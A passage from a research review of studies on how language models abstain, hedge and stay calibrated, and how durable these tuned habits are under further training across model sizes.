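The better ranking carried over to Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.79 with no further training. But the threshold didn't carry over, and 43% of the answers the selector let through were wrong. Its score was −0.012, slightly worse than never answering.

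An earlier phase of the same project tested smaller models, comparing a reward that penalized errors with one that treated errors and abstentions alike. On TriviaQA, the penalty raised the score by 0.13 for Qwen3 1.7B, 0.34 for SmolLM2 1.7B and 0.17 for Qwen3 14B. The largest and smallest improvements were both in 1.7B models, and only the 14B model's final score was above zero, at 0.034. The researchers caution against attributing these differences to size, partly because Qwen3 1.7B had extra supervised training first.

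The second study, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether abstention training improves a model's choice of what to withhold or just its answers. They compared methods at the same coverage c, the share of questions answered. The error rate among those answers is

$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

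where r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the starting model had got wrong. Suppose r₀ is 50%, c is 60% and G_dis is 85%. The error rate is 26.7% if the answers don't change, and 21.7% if G_ans is 5%.

TruthRL chose which answers to withhold no better than repeated sampling did before training. Its G_dis averaged 84.3% across three models and three sets of factual questions, while the untrained models reached 84.6% with semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. This agrees with the TruthRL developers' finding that a majority vote over samples reduced errors before training. TruthRL's advantage came from G_ans, which averaged 5.1%.

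The table shows error rates calculated from the published results and averaged over the three question sets. Each sampling column uses the same coverage as the method to its left, and the last column uses TruthRL's coverage.

| Model | R-Tuning | Untrained, with sampling | TruthRL | Untrained, with sampling | Trained for accuracy, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 22.5% | 28.6% | 33.9% | 28.4% |
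| Qwen3 8B | 33.7% | 27.7% | 28.1% | 29.4% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0% | 20.6% | 24.1% | 30.6% | 25.6% |

Repeated sampling from the untrained model did better than R-Tuning for all three models but worse than TruthRL. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. This method did better than TruthRL for both Qwen models and worse for Llama.

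A model trained with TruthRL needs to generate only one answer to each question, while sampling needs several, so the training can save computation even if it doesn't improve the model's judgment. The three models have 7B or 8B parameters, so the study can't show whether sampling would work as well for a 1B model.

### The case that small models gain a missing skill

The best evidence for a missing skill comes from models below about 2B parameters. Qwen2.5 1.5B could answer two thirds of the ARC questions, but its stated confidence did not indicate which answers were right. Hu also found AUROC near chance at 1.5B and much higher at 7B. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, larger models were better at predicting their own accuracy on new tasks, as one would expect if small models had less general self-knowledge for tuning to bring out.

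Training can also add an ability. Kapoor and colleagues had to change the models' internal features to get good results on open-ended questions, and the arithmetic models in Yax and colleagues' study learned to predict accuracy better than consistency alone would allow. A small model could gain a lot this way because it starts with so little. But the gain would probably be limited to topics close to those in its training data, so a benchmark on the same topics would overstate it.

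### The case for a better threshold at every size

The other view is that even very small models have useful information and mostly need a better rule for acting on it. The clearest support comes from Qwen3 0.6B, where changing one number raised accuracy from chance level to 81%. At 7B and 8B, repeated sampling matched TruthRL's choice of which answers to withhold. Small models could still gain more from tuning because their thresholds start further from the best setting and they have more wrong answers to withhold.

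For factual questions at 7B and above, the evidence favors the view that tuning brings out an existing ability, although the trained selector's higher AUROC shows that a change in threshold doesn't explain all of the gain. Below 2B, the evidence is mixed, perhaps because the studies measured different things. Qwen3 0.6B judged conclusions that someone else had written, whereas Qwen2.5 1.5B judged its own answers, and whatever caused its mistakes may also have kept it from detecting them. None of these studies applied all four tests to one habit in both a small and a large model.

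## Experiments on whether tuned habits survive further training

A model tuned to hedge or abstain usually gets more training afterwards, for example in coding or mathematics. Durability is how much of the tuned habit remains after this later training. If tuning only brought out an ability the model already had, it may have made only a small change that later training can easily undo. Few experiments have tested this directly.

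### The ideal experiment

A direct test would tune the same habit into models of several sizes, train each model further on something unrelated, and measure the habit again. It would also need a copy of each model that skipped the habit tuning but got the same later training, because later training can change the score by itself. Let s₀ be the untuned model's score, s_H the score after habit tuning, s_L the score after only the later training, and s_HL the score after both. Then

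$$\text{durability} = \frac{s_{HL}-s_L}{s_H-s_0}$$

Suppose habit tuning raises a model's score from 40 to 60, and training in coding then lowers it to 50. If the same coding training lowers the untuned control from 40 to 35, the tuned model keeps 15 points of its original 20-point lead, so durability is 75%. Without the control, only half of the gain would appear to have survived.

None of the studies covered here does all of this. Tülu 3 comes closest. It has checkpoints at two sizes from before and after its last training stage, which lowered abstention recall by 1 or 2 points, but it has no such control. The other experiments use only one model size, start with whatever habits a released model already has, or follow the tuning with training in the opposite direction.

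### How later training changes calibration

Pretrained models are typically well calibrated, and preference tuning tends to make them overconfident. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the calibration error of an 8B Llama model through pretraining, SFT, DPO and their own repair step. They attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a tuned model favors the chosen response more strongly than people do. If 70% of raters prefer a response, the model may come to prefer it almost every time. On multiple-choice questions, such a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not it is right.

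The repair was ordinary SFT on the correct letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table compares it with temperature scaling.

| Model | Calibration error before | With temperature scaling | After further SFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 62.1% | 66.1% |
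| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Temperature scaling alone removed 42% to 60% of the error, so much of the error came from general overconfidence. The SFT repair also reduced calibration error on a set of science questions that the models hadn't trained on, from 8.5–13.3% to 2.3–6.9%.

The repair left the models' general response quality about the same. GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's responses to the original's between 46% and 62% of the time. Some effects of preference tuning can therefore survive a short round of further training, even one that changes the model's confidence a lot. Vicuna, one of the four models, is a doubtful case because Xiao and colleagues list it as preference-tuned but describe only fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared.

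In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared further training with SFT, GRPO and DPO on Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained a separate copy with each method for 1,600 steps, using data from the same seven tasks, and averaged the results over those tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
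| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Calibration error fell under all three methods, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Xie and colleagues nonetheless describe both GRPO and DPO as degrading the reliability of the model's confidence. They attribute the smaller drops in calibration error under these two methods to higher accuracy.

They attribute SFT's advantage to the difference in what each method rewards. Suppose one of two answers is right 60% of the time, and the model gives it probability q. The SFT loss is lowest at q = 0.6, the true frequency. If reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest at q = 1, so reinforcement learning pushes confidence to extremes.

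The starting model's confidence on TriviaQA was already extreme. In one group of answers, 45% were right but the average confidence was 100%. In a group with 44% right, the average confidence was 1% after GRPO, compared with 46% in a group with the same accuracy after SFT.

Whether the repair lowered accuracy depended on the training text. SFT on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered the model's accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while SFT on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

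Neither study trained a repaired model on something else, so we don't know how long the repair would last. They also can't show an effect of model size, since one used four models of 7B or 8B parameters and the other compared training methods only at 4B.

### Mathematics training and abstention

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5B to 8B parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but rewarded only correct answers.

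Refusals of unanswerable questions fell in all four models. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers counted a refusal only if the final answer contained the exact phrase "I don't know", so they would have missed answers that pointed out the missing information in other words.

They then tested whether mixing a little abstention data into the same training would help. OpenAI's o3-mini made some of the problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key fact. The model being trained received the full reward for refusing to answer these. In a hand-checked sample, 87% of the edits were valid. The table shows refusal rates after training with either none or 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions.

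| Model | Edited mathematics, none | Edited mathematics, 10% | Factual questions, none | Factual questions, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |

Replacing a tenth of the data was enough to make the 7B and 8B models refuse often. Accuracy fell by 5 points or less on most sets of answerable mathematics problems, but two of the three models lost 7 or 8 points on one small set. All the factual questions were unanswerable, so the experiment did not test whether the models also began refusing factual questions they could have answered.

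The 1.5B model needed more abstention data. Its average refusal rate stayed around 15% with a 10% mixture but reached about 90% with a 30% mixture. To help interpret this, we can compare two strategies for a model that can't tell which problems are unanswerable. Refusing everything scores an average of m per problem, where m is the share of unanswerable problems, while answering everything scores (1 − m)a, where a is the model's accuracy on the rest. With a = 0.5, answering everything scores higher in the 10% mixture (0.45 against 0.10) and the 30% mixture (0.35 against 0.30), but lower in the 50% mixture (0.25 against 0.50).

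High refusal rates with the 50% mixture would therefore be weak evidence of judgment. But with the 30% mixture, the 1.5B model kept its accuracy of about 49% on answerable problems while refusing most unanswerable ones, so it could tell them apart. With the 10% mixture, it may have produced too few refusals for training to reinforce. It is also a specialized mathematics model, so its size may not explain these results.

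These models refused few unanswerable questions even before training, so the mixture gave them a stronger habit of refusing than the one mathematics training had removed. Shi and colleagues did not test whether a mixture can preserve a habit that a model already has from tuning. Preserving a habit might take less data, because the model would refuse often from the start.

### Reasoning training and missing tools

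A model that can call outside tools should also decline requests that need a tool it doesn't have. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with requests that each needed one of 296 tools, such as one that looks up a restaurant's address. The model had either no tools or only an irrelevant one. It failed if it invented a tool, misused the irrelevant one or made up an answer.

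Researchers used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on tool-use tasks, one that wrote out its reasoning before each call and one that did not. They then tried to repair the reasoning version with a prompt that prohibited unlisted tools, and separately with DPO. The reward column shows how well each version used the tools that were available.

| Version | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Tool-use reward |
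|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version with prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the rise in failures. However, the reasoning version also learned much more about using tools, gaining 0.23 in reward compared with 0.06 for the other version, and some of the extra failures may come from that learning. General instruction-following fell slightly on one test, from 62.4 before training to 59.8 after.

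Training on school mathematics also raised the failure rate steadily. This is closer to the ideal experiment because the later training had nothing to do with tools. But the researchers had not first tuned the model to decline such requests, so they measured the loss of a tendency the model already had.

The DPO pairs favored admitting that a tool was missing and using the right tool when it was available. DPO reversed about 62% of the rise in failures in both tests, but it also erased 48% of the gain in tool use. The loss was smaller when Shi and colleagues mixed abstention data into the original training, but the tasks are too different to show that mixing is better than correcting the model later.

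### Uncertainty words in written reasoning

Further training can also change how often a model expresses doubt while it reasons. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted uses of ten words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". In self-distillation, one copy of a model is given extra information, such as the solution to a problem, and another copy is trained to match its predictions without that information.

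When DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B could see the full solution, it used an average of 8.8 of these words per response instead of 182.5. Its responses were also much shorter, but the rate still fell from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens. The researchers then applied SFT to the original model using 800 correct responses, written either with the solution in view or without it. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2% after training on the first kind, but only to 51.0% after training on the second.

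Online self-distillation with full solutions also reduced the uncertainty words and cut the AIME score by about 40%. GRPO slightly increased both the uncertainty words and the score. In Qwen3 8B, GRPO reduced uncertainty words when the model's reasoning mode was on and increased them when it was off. So reinforcement learning can reduce or increase expressions of doubt, and the direction can depend on how the model reasons beforehand.

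This is only indirect evidence about hedging, because "wait" and "check" often mark a change of approach and don't necessarily indicate how sure the model is of its final answer. Kim and colleagues' main results come from models with 7B and 8B parameters, which is too narrow a range to show an effect of size.

### Do models drift back to pretrained behavior?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a theoretical reason to expect tuned behavior to be fragile. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts text better also compresses it better, because a token given probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. A token with a probability of 1/8, for example, takes three bits.

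The model has limited capacity and must compress a huge pretraining set and a small tuning set together. Adding a third, even smaller set makes the model compress both of the others less well. According to their theorem, the damage to each is inversely proportional to its size:

$$\frac{\text{damage to tuning data}}{\text{damage to pretraining data}} \approx \frac{\text{size of pretraining data}}{\text{size of tuning data}}$$

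If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the tuning set, further training worsens the model's fit to the tuning set roughly 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining set, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, in which the softer spring stretches further.

The theorem describes a model trained on all three sets together, whereas developers train in stages. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data. It depends on the size of each set but not on the content of the later examples, so its prediction is the same whether later training contradicts a habit or is unrelated to it.

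In their first experiment, they saved three successive checkpoints during SFT. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses always gave a lower loss than training the earlier one on the later one's responses. They conclude that moving back towards pretraining is easier than moving away from it. The loss might also have been lower just because the earlier checkpoint's responses were easier to predict.

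In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested what they call rebound. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more examples in the first stage began the second with higher scores for positivity or safety, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Among Qwen models of 0.5B, 4B and 7B, the larger ones' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later, which the researchers take as evidence that rebound grows with model size. They found the same pattern when they varied the amount of pretraining data for one small model.

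These experiments did not test hedging, sourcing or abstaining. One experiment used TruthfulQA, but only as training text. Since the later examples in the rebound tests directly opposed the earlier ones, the faster drop in larger models could also mean those models learned the new examples faster.

### Effects of the order of training

Some changes persist through further training. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tuned Mistral 7B with DPO in two ways. One run used β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and the other used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. The scores compare the log-probabilities of right and wrong responses, and a positive score favors the right one.

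| Test | β = 0.01 throughout | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The damage to logic and format remained after 200 steps at the lower value. The difference in resisting false claims, the test closest to an epistemic habit, was not statistically significant. Each path had only five runs, and each test had two to four questions.

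The longer path also had twice as many training steps, which may have caused the damage. Pollanen considers the loss more surprising because of the extra training, but a run with β = 0.01 for all 400 steps would be a better control. Both stages used DPO, so the experiment doesn't test how a tuned model responds to a different kind of training.

### Are elicited habits easily lost?

One argument that tuned habits are fragile is that eliciting a habit may change little more than a threshold, and a change that small should be easy to reverse. The second claim is weaker, because a small change is easy to reverse only if later training pushes in the opposite direction. Training unrelated to the threshold might leave it unchanged. A newly added ability could also be fragile, since later training might overwrite it.

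If elicited habits are more fragile than added abilities, they should fade faster under the same later training. The internal signal behind a faded habit should remain, and a few examples should restore the habit. None of the studies makes this comparison. The two confidence signals that Yax and colleagues separated, one learned early and the other late, would be good candidates for such a test.

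Some results suggest that later training mostly changes how a model uses its information. GRPO left Qwen3 4B's AUROC almost unchanged, and its confidence remained extreme. SFT on the same tasks made its confidence much more accurate. Refusals also came back quickly in Shi and colleagues' experiments. When at least 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the two instruction-tuned models often reached high refusal rates within 50 steps.

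But the losses in those experiments don't show that the habit was shallow. The rewards in the mathematics training discouraged refusing, and even a deeply learned habit might fade under such rewards. A fairer test would use later training that rewards abstaining and answering equally, or that includes no questions.

Yin and colleagues' results count against the idea that later training only moves a threshold. Their prompt reduced failures when the model had no tool by less than 3 points, although an instruction should help if the model only needs to be more cautious. After mathematics training, the model's internal activations also changed more on tool requests than on mathematics problems. In a separate analysis, the model trained on tool use showed similar changes on both kinds of input, so the effect may not be specific to tools.

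### Does durability depend on size?

The best comparison across model sizes for a habit close to abstention comes from released models. Yin and colleagues ran their missing-tool tests on ordinary models and on the reasoning versions from the same families.

| Model | No tool, ordinary | No tool, reasoning | Irrelevant tool, ordinary | Irrelevant tool, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
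| Qwen3 235B | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 1T | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

The two Qwen models started with almost the same failure rates. With no tool, the rate rose by 26 points in the small model and 2.4 in the large one, which suggests that the large model's caution lasted better. But with an irrelevant tool, the rates rose by nearly the same amount, 8.1 and 7.4 points. The developers may also have trained the two sizes differently.

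In Ji and colleagues' rebound tests, by contrast, the larger models lost their tuned behavior faster at first. The two findings are compatible if larger models keep a habit better when later training is unrelated to it but learn faster from examples that contradict it. To test this, researchers would need to tune models of each size on the same habit, then give each size both kinds of later training.
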